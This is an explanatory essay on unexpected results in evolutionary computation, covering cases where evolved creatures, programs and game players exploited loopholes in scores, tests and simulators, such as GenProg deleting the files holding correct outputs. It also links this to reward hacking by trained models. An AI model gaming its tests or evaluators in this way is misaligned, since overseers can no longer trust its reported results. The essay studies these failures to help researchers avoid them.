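# What Surprises in Evolutionary Computation Teach about Unanticipated Capabilities

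## How evolutionary search works and what counts as a surprise

Evolutionary computation is a branch of computer science that borrows its method from natural selection. A researcher writes a program, called an evolutionary algorithm, that creates many candidate solutions to a problem, scores each one, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats the cycle until a candidate is good enough or time runs out. The idea goes back to the 1950s. Eiben and Schoenauer (2005), in *Evolutionary Computing*, trace three separate versions to the 1960s, two from the United States and one from Germany, which researchers came to see as a single technique only in the early 1990s. By then its uses included university timetables, crew schedules, fluid mechanics and art.

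People who work with evolutionary algorithms have many stories about runs that produced something nobody had planned. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) published 32 of them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, which was, to their knowledge, the first such collection. They use "digital evolution" to mean any evolutionary process that runs on digital genomes, even if the evolved programs later control real robots and circuits. Following one cycle by hand helps show where the surprises come from.

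### One generation, worked through

Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, illustrates the method with a robot that must get from an entrance to an exit in at most 100 moves. Two bits encode each move (00 for backward, 01 for left, 10 for forward, 11 for right), so a 200-bit string describes a whole journey. A toy version with four moves can be worked out on paper. The robot moves one square at a time on an open grid, and the exit is three squares ahead and one to the right of where it starts.

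The starting population is four random strings of eight bits. Each string is a genotype, the encoded description of a candidate. The journey it produces is the phenotype. The encoding is the rule that turns genotype into phenotype, here the two-bit code. The fitness function gives each candidate a score, here 8 minus the robot's distance from the exit after its fourth move, measured in squares along rows and columns.

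| Candidate | Genotype | Journey | Squares from exit | Score | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10100110 | forward, forward, left, forward | 2 | 6 | 1/2 |
| B | 11001001 | right, backward, forward, left | 4 | 4 | 1/3 |
| C | 00010001 | backward, left, backward, left | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 00011100 | backward, left, right, backward | 6 | 2 | 1/6 |

The next step is to select parents. Under proportional selection, which was the usual scheme for a long time, a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is its score divided by the total score, which is 12 here. Suppose the draw pairs A with B and then A with D, so C leaves no offspring.

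Recombination, or crossover, cuts both parents at the same place and swaps the ends. Cutting A and B in the middle gives 10101001 (forward, forward, forward, left) and 11000110 (right, backward, left, forward). These score 6 and 4, no better than their parents. Mutation then flips a few bits at random. If it flips the seventh bit of 10101001, the string becomes 10101011, which is three moves forward and one to the right. That robot ends on the exit and scores 8. Cutting A and D at the same place gives offspring that score 6 and 2, so the population's average score rises from 3 to 5 in one generation.

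The mutation was lucky. Mitchell gives 0.001 per bit as an example mutation rate, and at that rate four eight-bit strings would average one flip about every thirty generations. Real populations are larger, and a run typically lasts 50 to 500 generations or more. Two runs that start from different random numbers generally differ in their details, so researchers report averages over many runs.

This procedure contains no concept of a robot or an exit. Eiben and Schoenauer point out that the fitness function is very often the algorithm's only information about the problem. The survey *Evolutionary Algorithms in Approximate Computing* (2021) describes this as an advantage over gradient-based methods, because an evolutionary algorithm assumes only that the objective can produce a value. In the toy problem, four of the 256 possible strings end on the exit, and all score 8 regardless of route. If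 there were a wall on the floor and the simulator failed to check for it, a string that took the robot through the wall to the exit would also score 8.

The whole evaluator therefore determines which candidates reproduce, meaning everything that goes into the score: the fitness function, the test data, and the simulator or measuring equipment. Eiben and Schoenauer estimate that evaluation takes 99 percent of the computing in most real-world problems, which gives researchers a strong reason to settle for a quick, approximate evaluator.

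### Programs, organisms and circuits

In genetic programming, the candidates are computer programs rather than strings of moves. The programs are usually trees of nested expressions, and crossover swaps branches between two trees. The score might be the number of test cases a program passes. Because the trees can grow and shrink, the researcher does not fix the size of the solution in advance.

Artificial life is the study of digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for processor time or memory. These systems often have no fitness function. Lehman and colleagues compare a search with a fitness function to horse breeding, where the breeder picks the fastest animals, and artificial life to nature, where whatever survives and reproduces spreads. Researchers mostly use these systems to study evolution itself, not to make a product.

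Other groups evolve electronic circuits, using a genotype that specifies how to connect the elements of a reconfigurable chip. Some researchers score each candidate in simulation. Others load every candidate onto a real chip or board and measure what it does, which makes the physics of the device part of the evaluator. This is called intrinsic hardware evolution.

Most current AI systems, including language models, are trained by gradient descent rather than evolution. Gradient descent moves all of a model's parameters a little in the direction that most reduces a loss, a number that measures error. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, a textbook chapter, explains that the backpropagation algorithm efficiently calculates the gradient of the objective for each parameter. An evolutionary algorithm makes random changes without a gradient to guide them and gets information only by scoring complete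 candidates, though some evolutionary methods are mathematically close to taking a gradient step. Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when reward follows them. It usually does so by gradient descent, but the reward can be any number that a game, a simulator or a judge returns, so, like a fitness score, it may not measure what the designer wanted.

### Surprise as a fact about the observer

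A program can surprise the person who wrote it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing answered the objection that a machine can never take us by surprise. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," he replied, and he blamed this on doing too little calculation, or doing it hastily, before deciding what to expect. He thought the objection falsely assumed that a mind that knows a fact also knows all of its consequences. Computer science has since strengthened his point by showing that the outcomes of many programs can't be predicted without running them.

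Lehman and colleagues define surprise as observing an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, whether those came from intuition, past experience or a theoretical model. They stress that surprise in this sense is subjective, so the same result can surprise one experimenter but not another.

Researchers can overlook a surprising result if they don't know what theory predicts. In one anecdote, Carole Knibbe, then a doctoral student, was working with Aevol, a computer model of genome evolution, and her project seemed to be failing. She ran into the bioinformatician Laurent Duret and told him that her only clear result was a link between mutation rate and the size of both the coding and noncoding parts of the genome. She thought this was surely trivial, but Duret knew that theory predicted the link only for the coding part. The result opened a new line of research.

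People overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it happened, and many of the anecdotes look obvious after the explanation. Lehman and colleagues ask readers to allow for this, and argue that experimenters are well placed to report their own surprise. That argument is reasonable but limited, because few of the experimenters can have written down what they expected beforehand. Telling a good story can make them remember a firmer expectation than they had, as easily as hindsight can make them remember a weaker one.

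An older account, *Surprise versus unsurprise* (Ronald and Sipper, 2001), defines surprise differently, using two languages. A designer uses one to specify the parts of a system and their local interactions, and an observer uses the other to describe what the running system does. Surprise arises when the observer knows the design in full and still cannot see how it leads to the behaviour. For an evolved robot, the design language covers sensor readings and motor actions, while the observer talks about avoiding obstacles or following walls. They add that the fitness function usually belongs to the observer's language. The researcher therefore specifies a behaviour and leaves the parts to the search.

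The two accounts can disagree. Ronald and Sipper imagine an evolved cleaning robot that clears 72 percent of the litter it finds, though its designer can't fully explain how. They call this "unsurprising surprise" because anyone who uses such methods learns to expect it. Under Lehman and colleagues' definition, the robot's success would be no surprise if the designer had hoped for about that much. Expectation is the better measure for studying what could have warned a researcher, because a researcher can state an expectation in advance and compare it with the result. The lack of a full explanation also matters, because it makes a wrong expectation hard to notice from the design alone.

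### Exploits, unforeseen solutions and untargeted abilities

An outcome can depart from expectations in different ways. An exploit is a strategy that earns a high score without doing the intended task. When researchers used an evolutionary program to repair a faulty sorting routine, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, and the tests did not count an empty list as out of order. An unforeseen solution does the intended task, but in a way the researchers had not expected. For example, a simulated six-legged robot walked without putting a foot on the ground by turning over and using its elbows. An untargeted ability appears even though the score did not directly reward it. In one experiment with small robots, the score depended on finding food and avoiding poison. After their competitors had adapted to treat blue as a sign of food, some robots began switching on their blue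 lights beside the poison.

To confirm an exploit, somebody has to look at the candidate itself instead of its score, and one look is often enough. To confirm an unforeseen solution, somebody has to check independently that it does the task. Babak Hodjat encountered such a solution when he tested a computing platform on the multiplexer problem, in which a program must learn to pass on the right one of several input signals. The evolved solutions seemed to have too few rules to be correct, and the experimenters suspected a bug in the scoring. Nobody could have told from the score alone whether this was an exploit, but the experimenters ran the solutions on every possible input, and every answer was right.

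Untargeted abilities are the hardest to establish, because "not directly rewarded" is a claim about both the score and the behaviour. Nobody gave the robots points for misleading signals, yet a robot that sent its rivals to the poison presumably gained indirectly. An ability can also be part of an unforeseen solution. Laura Grabowski and her colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients whose end they could not sense, and expected even the best of them to take one step too many. One run produced an organism that counted its steps and stopped exactly at the end. The score rewarded staying on the trail, and counting helped the organism do that.

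Lehman and colleagues sort their anecdotes by other criteria, into four groups.

| Group in the collection | What it contains | Mostly |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified fitness functions | Cases where the score and the experimenter's intention come apart | Exploits |
| Unintended debugging | Cases that bring to light an unknown bug in software or hardware | Exploits |
| Exceeded experimenter expectations | Legitimate results beyond what the experimenter thought evolution would produce | Unforeseen solutions |
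| Convergence with biology | Results that resemble something in nature | Unforeseen solutions and untargeted abilities |

The match is loose, and Lehman and colleagues say only that the anecdotes "roughly clustered". Their debugging group includes a simulated robot arm whose main motor didn't work because of a bug in a new version of the simulator. The evolved controller swung the elbow slowly away from the target and whipped it back, so that inertia turned the whole robot, and repeated this until the arm reached the target. This is an unforeseen solution, because the arm did its task despite the bug. The biology group is the most mixed, since resemblance to nature is unrelated to what the score rewarded. It includes parasites among digital organisms and also "bloat", the tendency of evolved programs to fill up with useless code that shields the working parts from mutation. Nobody selected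 for bloat, but it is hardly an ability.

### How the stories came to be collected

The collection began with a suggestion by Elizabeth Ostrowski in the Digital Evolution lab at Michigan State University, more than a decade before the final version appeared in *Artificial Life* in 2020. The method came from Tim Taylor, who had already written an article by openly inviting contributions and giving authorship to everyone whose contribution he accepted. The three organisers, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic, sent a call for anecdotes to the field's mailing lists and received 90 submissions. From these they picked a "greatest hits" collection of 32 anecdotes, which represent the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone who co-wrote a chosen submission became a co-author of the paper.

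The stories are first-hand accounts from people who ran the experiments, and the organisers describe them as fact-checked. This makes them more reliable than the versions that had circulated in talks and at conferences, although a selection of the best stories cannot show how often such surprises happen. The organisers also wanted to show that digital evolution can teach us about biological evolution. Biologists often told them it was "only a simulation" and could not, and researchers in the field would answer with anecdotes like these, which were not very persuasive while they were still hearsay.

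Most of the results had not been published before, and Lehman and colleagues give several reasons. Surprise is subjective, and many scientists think it has no place in a paper. The surprising result was usually irrelevant to the study or an obstacle to it, so the researchers fixed the bug, changed the score and moved on. Academic articles also conventionally present only the final, successful experiments, and reviewers often punish those who depart from this. A published method can therefore seem to have worked more smoothly than it did, and Lehman and colleagues advise newcomers to adjust their expectations when they apply a published technique to a new domain.

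## Scores that can be earned without doing the task

Several different behaviours can usually raise a fitness score. A researcher who wants robots to walk might measure how far each one travels, but a robot can also travel by rolling, sliding or toppling over. If one random change to a robot's body raises the score a little, while walking needs twenty changes that work together, the robot with the single change will appear first and leave the most offspring. A later robot that can half walk will probably score worse than those offspring and die out.

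Lehman and colleagues write that the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for. They add that a loophole in the score is often easier to reach than the intended behaviour.

### Creatures that fell over

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, together with the small neural networks that drove their joints. He hoped they would move over land with limbs or snake-like motion, so he scored each one by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Instead, they evolved into tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some added a somersault to keep moving. A stiff column that topples around its foot moves its centre sideways by half its height, so a taller column travels farther, and it needs no working joints.

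The score didn't account for where a creature's energy came from. Every creature began its trial standing up, so a tall body started with energy it had done nothing to earn. Sims removed the exploit by switching off each body's muscles and letting it settle until its centre of mass stopped sinking. Only then did he start measuring, and his runs went on to produce creatures that crawled, hopped and rocked themselves along. When he later made pairs of creatures compete for a cube, he also placed taller creatures further back so that they couldn't win by falling onto it.

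Peter Krcah later used a different simulator to breed creatures that would jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the test. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still. Krcah then scored each creature by the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. A tower that stood still now scored nothing, because its lowest block never left the ground.

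Some of the new creatures were extremely tall, and their jump scores had improved nearly tenfold. When Krcah watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

Rough arithmetic shows why each body won. The table assumes that weight is spread evenly through the jumper and the tower, and it uses made-up example heights for the tower and the pole.

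| Body | Behaviour | First score: highest centre of gravity | Revised score: highest position of the block that started lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumper, 15 cm | Jumps 7 cm | 14.5 cm | 7 cm |
| Tower, 40 cm | Stands still | 20 cm | 0 cm |
| Top-heavy pole, 70 cm | Falls and turns over | More than 35 cm | About 70 cm |

A creature could gain more under both scores by being tall than by jumping. Lengthening a pole only requires changing the size of a block, whereas jumping better requires well-timed forces at several joints. The revision penalised the static tower but still rewarded height in any body that could turn upside down, and Lehman and colleagues do not report a third score.

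### Goodhart's law without anyone gaming the measure

Social scientists call this pattern Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Strathern with the general version, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. Krcah's first score is a good example. Among small creatures of similar build, the one whose centre of gravity rises highest is probably the best jumper, but the score became misleading when selection began to favour anything that raised it, including a taller body.

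People in a bank or a school know about the target and adjust their conduct to it. An evolving population doesn't know about the target, but the measure still fails. According to the research summary in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), the gap between a proxy and the real goal it stands in for is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimiser intends, and it widens as the optimisation gets stronger.

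According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the effect of stronger selection depends on whether the true goal or the error that separates it from the score has the heavier tail, meaning that it takes extreme values more readily. If the goal does, most candidates with extreme scores are good, and selecting harder helps. As the error's tail grows heavier, selecting harder first becomes useless and then harmful, because the expected value of the goal falls as the score rises. In Krcah's first experiment, the goal was the height of the jump and the error came from the height of the body. Jumps reached a few centimetres, but bodies could grow far taller, so the highest scores went to creatures that didn't jump at all.

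### Program repairs that passed every test

GenProg uses genetic programming to repair faulty software, and scores each candidate by the number of the user's tests it passes. In *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Weimer (2013) described the strange repairs that he and his colleagues encountered while developing it. He compared automated repair to a child who gets into the bath but doesn't wash, because nobody mentioned washing.

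One of the first programs GenProg was used to repair was a small web server with a security hole in its code for handling POST requests, which browsers use to submit data. Five tests checked functions such as fetching a page. GenProg deleted the POST function, which closed the hole and passed all five tests but left the server unable to accept submissions. Adding a sixth test was enough to get a good repair.

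The sorting program that returned an empty list came from an evaluation by MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The tests checked that the output was in order but not that it contained the same items as the input, so an empty list passed. For a list of numbers, only one output meets both requirements. Weimer reports that more tests again gave a better repair.

In one experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, but when the researchers read them, they were still clearly broken. One candidate had deleted the files, and with nothing left to compare against, the scoring code gave full marks to every program in the population. The researchers had described the correct output accurately but stored it where the candidates could change it, so more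 tests of the same kind would not have helped.

Another project limited how much processor time a candidate could use, because a random change can easily create a program that never stops. GenProg produced programs that slept forever. A sleeping program uses no processor time, so it never reached the limit. The researchers wanted programs that finish, but they measured computation instead. A limit on elapsed time would catch these programs, but it must be combined with a test of the output. Weimer warns against tests that pass any program completed within ten seconds, since an empty program completes immediately.

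In one later exploit, GenProg's test software interpreted a status code differently from the test software of the programming language PHP, so a program that always crashed counted as having passed. Lehman and colleagues say that changing the score or forbidding certain behaviours eventually led to properly repaired programs in the cases of the empty list, the deleted files and the sleeping programs. Weimer concluded more generally that a repair can be no better than the repair technique or the tests, whichever is weaker. The anecdotes do not show how often GenProg's accepted repairs were wrong, but researchers later measured this.

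### Food, then poison

Sometimes the score measures the right thing but the test material reveals the answer. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015) studied why neural networks lose old skills when they learn new ones. Its simulated organisms had to learn which items were food and which were poison. A network's score was the amount of food it ate minus the amount of poison, and the researchers randomly reassigned which items were edible so that evolution could not build the answers into the networks.

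In an early version of the experiment, some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. Lehman and colleagues compare this to a blind person identifying poisonous mushrooms by colour. The networks succeeded because food and poison always alternated, so a network could eat every other item for its whole life without identifying any of them.

In the published design, a lifetime contains 120 items, half of them food. If these alternated, a network that ate every other item, starting with the first, would eat all 60 food items and no poison. A network that learned would do slightly worse on average, because it would have to taste some items to find out what they were. So the exploit was easier to evolve than learning and scored higher. When the order is random, a network that eats every other item eats as much poison as food on average, so its expected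 score is zero.

Randomising the order solved the problem. Each day in the published experiment still has exactly two food items and two poisonous ones, and a network could in principle use this weaker regularity. But Ellefsen and colleagues also switched off further learning and measured what the evolved networks remembered, a check that does not rely on the fitness score.

Fixed test conditions can have this effect on bodies too. In *Co-evolving morphology and control of soft robots using a single genome* (2022), simulated robots had to cross terrain that was identical in every run. Many evolved big jumps that always landed on the same spots. These robots did cross the terrain, so this was an exploit only if the researchers wanted robots that could cross any terrain.

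### A lens 23 metres long

The organisers of the 1990 International Lens Design Conference challenged optical designers to solve a problem called the monochromatic quartet. The aim was a sharp image, with light from a single point landing in as small a spot as possible. The best entry had a blur spot of 0.00218 mm, and people believed that the best entries could not be improved. *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies* (Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2007) reports an evolved design with a spot of 0.00167 mm, 23 percent smaller. That design was 23 metres long, and Lehman and colleagues say that one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick.

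Their account also says that the evolved design won by a factor of two, but Gagné and colleagues report a smaller advantage. The factor of two seems to come from a second problem that the same team worked on.

The 23-metre design broke no rule, since the problem did not limit the size. It is a real improvement as an answer to a mathematical puzzle, and the team entered it in a competition for results that rival human work. It would be an exploit only to someone who wanted a lens they could build.

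The second problem was a real commission for an imaging lens that had to fit into 44 mm. Limits on length and diameter ruled out the giant lenses. The evolved design was almost twice as good as one that human experts had produced in about 40 hours. Thibault, Gagné and colleagues (2005), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design*, then simulated small manufacturing errors in every thickness and position, generating 20 imperfect copies of each design. The blur spot grew by 300 percent on average for the human design and by 850 percent for the evolved one. They estimated that 90 percent of lenses built to the human design would have a spot smaller than 32 micrometres, while the same share of lenses built to the evolved design would have a spot smaller than 63 micrometres.

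So the advantage disappeared when anyone tried to make the lens. The score left out manufacturing errors, just as the earlier one had left out size. Thibault and colleagues proposed adding sensitivity to these errors as another objective.

### Were the researchers just careless?

The researchers arguably share the blame for these failures because they wrote poor scores. Five tests are very few for a web server, and Weimer found tests in large open-source projects that pass only if the date is earlier than December 31, 2012. He recommends asking whether an empty program, an endless loop, or a program that always crashes could pass a given test. Asking whether an empty program could pass would have exposed the flaw in the sorting test before anyone ran GenProg. Lehman and colleagues also say that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what a score will produce, which suggests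 that at least some of the failures were avoidable.

But several of the scores were good by the standards of their fields. Marc Schoenauer and his colleagues tried to infer the layers of rock underground from the echoes of controlled explosions, using a criterion that was standard in geology. Evolution produced layouts with very high scores, but they were chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks, and an expert said that nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data could accept them. The criterion had presumably worked for geologists because they would never propose such layouts. Programmers' tests are similarly meant to catch the mistakes that programmers make. A score can be good enough for the candidates that people would think of and still fail on the ones that random variation produces. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives a similar explanation for reward hacking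 by trained models, whose outputs move into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered.

Being careful after the first failure did not always help either. Krcah's second score failed even though he knew about the towers when he wrote it. William Punch and a group of physicists used a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms to search for low-energy arrangements. The lowest-energy arrangement put all the atoms at a single point. The physicists corrected the model, but the next result violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Charles Ofria needed three attempts to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication. He first tested each mutant in isolation and removed the fast ones, but the organisms evolved to stop replicating when they received the test's fixed inputs. He then varied the inputs, but organisms that used their speed-up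 only some of the time could still pass. His third method, comparing each organism's replication rate with that of its ancestors, worked.

Carelessness therefore explains only some of these cases. Randomizing the order was enough to fix the food and poison experiment, because it removed the alternating pattern completely. But Krcah's score still rewarded height after his change, and the physicists' model was still wrong somewhere else after their correction. Some requirements are also hard to write down at all. Thibault and colleagues say that the shape of a lens is hard to put into numbers and has more to do with the designer's personal feeling.

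Sims had used a better jumping score before Krcah's experiments. He measured the greatest height reached by a creature's lowest part. A somersaulting pole scores much lower on this measure because its head is near the ground when its foot is high. His creatures still got into the air without jumping because of an error in how the simulator handled collisions, and his swimmers gained speed from another error in the same simulator.

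## Errors in simulators and software

The error that sped up Sims's swimmers was in the arithmetic that calculated their movement over time. Every physics simulator is an approximation, and its errors can slow a creature down or speed it up. Creatures that lose speed leave few offspring, so researchers rarely notice those errors. A creature that gains a little energy from an error leaves more offspring, and some of their mutations increase the gain, so selection favors it like any other advantage.

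Programmers mostly test their simulators, as they do the scores, on the cases they expect, but an evolutionary run can simulate tens of thousands of odd bodies.

### How a time step creates energy

A simulator moves time forward in small steps. The simplest rule, the Euler method, takes a body's velocity and acceleration at the start of each step and treats both as constant until the next one. For a weight on a frictionless spring, the acceleration is −ω²x, where x is the distance from the resting position and ω measures how fast the weight oscillates. If v is the velocity and Δt is the length of a step, the Euler method gives:

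- new x = x + vΔt
- new v = v − ω²xΔt

The energy is proportional to v² + ω²x². Substituting the new values cancels the terms −2ω²xvΔt and +2ω²xvΔt, leaving the old energy multiplied by 1 + (ωΔt)². The simulated spring therefore gains energy at every step, whereas a real frictionless spring's energy would stay constant.

If ω is 10 per second and a step lasts 0.01 seconds, the factor is 1.01. After 1,000 steps, or ten simulated seconds, the energy has grown about 21,000-fold. The amplitude, which is how far the weight swings, is proportional to the square root of the energy, so it is about 145 times larger. Slower oscillations gain far less energy.

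| ω (per second) | Swings per second | Energy factor per step | Amplitude after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 1.0001 | 1.05 times larger |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.0025 | 3.5 times larger |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.01 | 145 times larger |
| 20 | 3.2 | 1.04 | About 330 million times larger |

A programmer who tested this simulator on a slow spring would see a 5 percent error and might well accept it. Halving the time step reduces the error, but at ω = 10 the amplitude would still grow about 12-fold in ten seconds.

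Sims's simulator first used the Euler method, which worked well for typical motion. According to Lehman and colleagues, some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The spring example shows why quick twitches would help, even though these creatures were not ideal springs and lost energy to the water. The example also suggests why the parts were small, since a lighter weight on the same spring oscillates faster. Sims switched to a more accurate method that estimates its own error and adjusts the time step. The jumping creatures had used a different fault. If two corners of a creature's body struck each other in a certain way, the collision code threw the creature into the air.

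Nick Cheney and his colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells in a simulator that saved computation by estimating how short a time step each robot needed. It treated robots with many cells as less stable and gave them shorter steps, so robots with few cells got longer ones. The robots evolved to have only a few cells.

When the simulator used long time steps, a robot's lowest cells could be above the ground at one step and well below it at the next, before the simulator registered a collision. The simulator then pushed them back up. A real cell would need energy to press itself into the ground, but these cells sank without using any, so the push gave them extra energy. If the push grows with depth as a spring's force does, a cell that sinks ten times as deep gets a hundred times the energy. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor.

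### Numbers that nobody expected

Robert Feldt used genetic programming to write software for a brake that stops landing aircraft. The aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums of tape, and the program controls the pressure on the drums. According to *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998), the program had to stop aircraft of 4,000 to 25,000 kilograms within 335 metres. It also had to keep the force on the cable and tape below 360 kilonewtons, the pilot's deceleration below 2.8 times gravity, and the force at the hook within a set limit. A perfect program would have a total penalty of zero.

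Feldt expected the task to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He couldn't find a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The programs were creating a force too large for the computer to store, and its value rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no strain on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot.

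A check that compared the recorded forces with the energy the aircraft had lost would have rejected a force of zero. The most energetic aircraft in the specification carries 88.1 million joules, and stopping it within 335 metres takes an average force of at least 263 kilonewtons. Feldt's published experiment also shows how implausible the early scores were. He evolved 80 programs, each from a population of 1,000 over 200 generations, and tested them on 10,000 landings. The best program failed on 392 and the average program on about 1,300. He warned that the evaluation environment must be free from errors because it is "a single point of failure". It scores every program, so one fault can misdirect the whole search.

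The carbon model that put all the atoms at one point had a similar weakness. The physicists were hoping for a new low-energy structure like the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon atoms. When they asked why the genetic algorithm had violated the laws of physics, William Punch's team asked why the physics model had not caught that case. Lehman and colleagues do not give the model's formula, but the Buckingham potential, another common model of the forces between atoms, shows how this can happen. Its repulsion has a finite maximum, while its attraction grows without limit as two atoms get closer. The formula works well at ordinary distances, where the repulsion keeps the atoms apart. But a search that can place atoms anywhere can put them so close together that the attraction exceeds the repulsion, and the calculated energy then falls without limit.

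Other people's software can also be part of the evaluator. In 1997, the final project in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate AI class was a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. Most students submitted programs that searched ahead through possible moves, but one entry was an evolved neural network. Its outputs went through an exponential function, so it could choose squares extremely far away. It evolved to make such a move immediately, and it won many games because its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed. At one byte per square, a board a million squares on each side would take a terabyte. The network won these games without learning to play, and its distant moves would have been poor against an opponent that stored only the occupied squares.

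### How often the Q*bert bug appeared

In the arcade game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colours and avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained a neural network with about 1.7 million parameters to play the Atari version, using a simple evolution strategy from the 1970s. In each generation, the algorithm made 798 randomly perturbed copies of the network, let each play one game, and moved the parameters toward a weighted average of the 50 best.

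One evolved Q*bert player finished the first level and then hopped around seemingly at random. The game didn't move on to the second level. The platforms blinked, and the player scored close to a million points before the time limit ended the game, compared with a previous record of around 24,000. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why this happened, and Lehman and colleagues report that even the developers of the original Q*bert, which was a different version, had never heard of the bug.

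The bug was hard to trigger. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested the same network 30 times, with up to 30 random idle moves at the start of each game, and 22 of the games ended with low scores. They also repeated the training three times, and these were the average scores after what they count as five hours:

| Training run | Average over 30 games |
|---|---|
| First | 263,242 |
| Second | 16,673 |
| Third | 5,137 |

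Eight games of nearly a million points each, out of 30, would account for roughly the first figure, so only one of these three runs seems to have found the bug. Three runs with a related algorithm from OpenAI averaged at most 12,775 points. A team that trained only one network would probably have missed the bug, and someone who watched the successful network play a single game would have had about a three in four chance of missing it.

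An exploit can rank highest even if it usually fails. The first network failed in most of its games, but its average score was almost sixteen times the second network's. During training, each copy was scored on a single game, so a copy that triggered the bug once went to the top of the ranking.

Another player stopped trying to finish the level and repeatedly lured an enemy into following it off the edge. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say that the player lost a life each time but earned enough points from the enemy's death to get a new one. Lehman and colleagues say that a known bug kept the game from counting the lost life. If the first account is right, the trick didn't depend on a bug, and the flaw was in how the game awards points and lives.

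### Patching and watching

The obvious remedy is to fix the error and run the search again. This worked for Sims, whose creatures then evolved ways of moving that obeyed the simulated physics. It also worked for the video game NERO, in which players trained robots to get around walls. The robots evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the Torque game engine and carried them straight up the walls. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots walked around the walls.

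A patch removes one known error, though, and nobody can tell from it how many others remain. The physicists gave up after their second patch. Cheney's group increased the damping when a robot touched the ground, raised the minimum size, and adjusted the calculation of the time step. The minimum size also rules out some small robots that don't exploit simulator errors, so a patch can narrow what the search can find.

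Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to look at their simulated solutions regularly instead of relying on the score. A robot that climbs a wall is easy to spot, but watching is less useful when the fault is in a number. Feldt's aircraft seemed to be braking very efficiently, and a score that was too good too early revealed the bug. The viewer also has to know what correct behaviour looks like, which is easy for a falling tower but harder for a strange soft robot, whose way of moving might be a real discovery.

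### Noise and the gap between simulation and reality

The best way to check a simulated robot is to build it or run its program on a real one. Researchers call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the reality gap. In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned of "a near certainty" that programs that worked well on simulated robots would completely fail on real ones.

In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested whether adding random noise to a simulator could narrow the gap between simulation and reality. They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across, and built the simulator from careful measurements of its motors and sensors. They evolved neural networks for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and moving toward a lamp. The simulator had either no noise, as much noise as they had measured on the real robot, or twice as much.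 They did five runs for each combination of task and noise level, and each run consisted of 1,000 evaluations of two 20-second trials. One run would have taken 11 hours on a real robot, but the simulated obstacle runs took about 40 minutes each.

They then loaded the evolved networks onto the Khepera and judged, on a scale of ten, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

| Noise in the simulator | Match when avoiding obstacles | Match when seeking light |
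|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

Each figure is an average of five subjective scores given by the researchers themselves, so the small differences mean little. The individual failures are more informative. Without noise, one simulated robot circled the room forever by turning exactly ninety degrees every time. The real robot never turned exactly ninety degrees, and because its network was blind on one side, it ran into things. With double noise, another simulated robot moved forward only when random fluctuations raised both of its light sensor signals high enough at once. The real sensors fluctuated less, so the real robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed away from the lamp. Evolution can therefore exploit simulated noise that the real world lacks, as it does other simulator errors.

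*Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) developed the idea into a general method. An evolutionary run typically needs hundreds of thousands of evaluations, so the simulator has to be fast and can't model everything well. The researcher decides which features of the world the robot needs for its task and models those. The researcher then varies everything else in the simulator at random from trial to trial, so a controller that depends on it scores unreliably. Jakobi used this approach to evolve controllers that let a robot at the University of Sussex tell a triangle from a square and steer toward the triangle. Controllers that scored reliably in simulation were also extremely robust on the real robot.

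Robotics researchers now use much the same idea under the name domain randomisation, mostly with reinforcement learning. When they train a walking robot in simulation, for example, they vary the friction of the floor, the weight of the body, the strength of the motors and the delay in the sensors between trials. A single controller has to cope with all of these conditions, and the researchers hope that real conditions fall within the range.

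Randomising the simulated worlds protects only against errors in the features that somebody thought to vary. If every world uses the same faulty collision code, a controller can exploit it in all of them. Evolution can also favour an unreliable exploit, as the Q*bert player shows, because a strategy that fails in 22 games out of 30 can still have the best average score.

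## Circuits that used physics their designers had ignored

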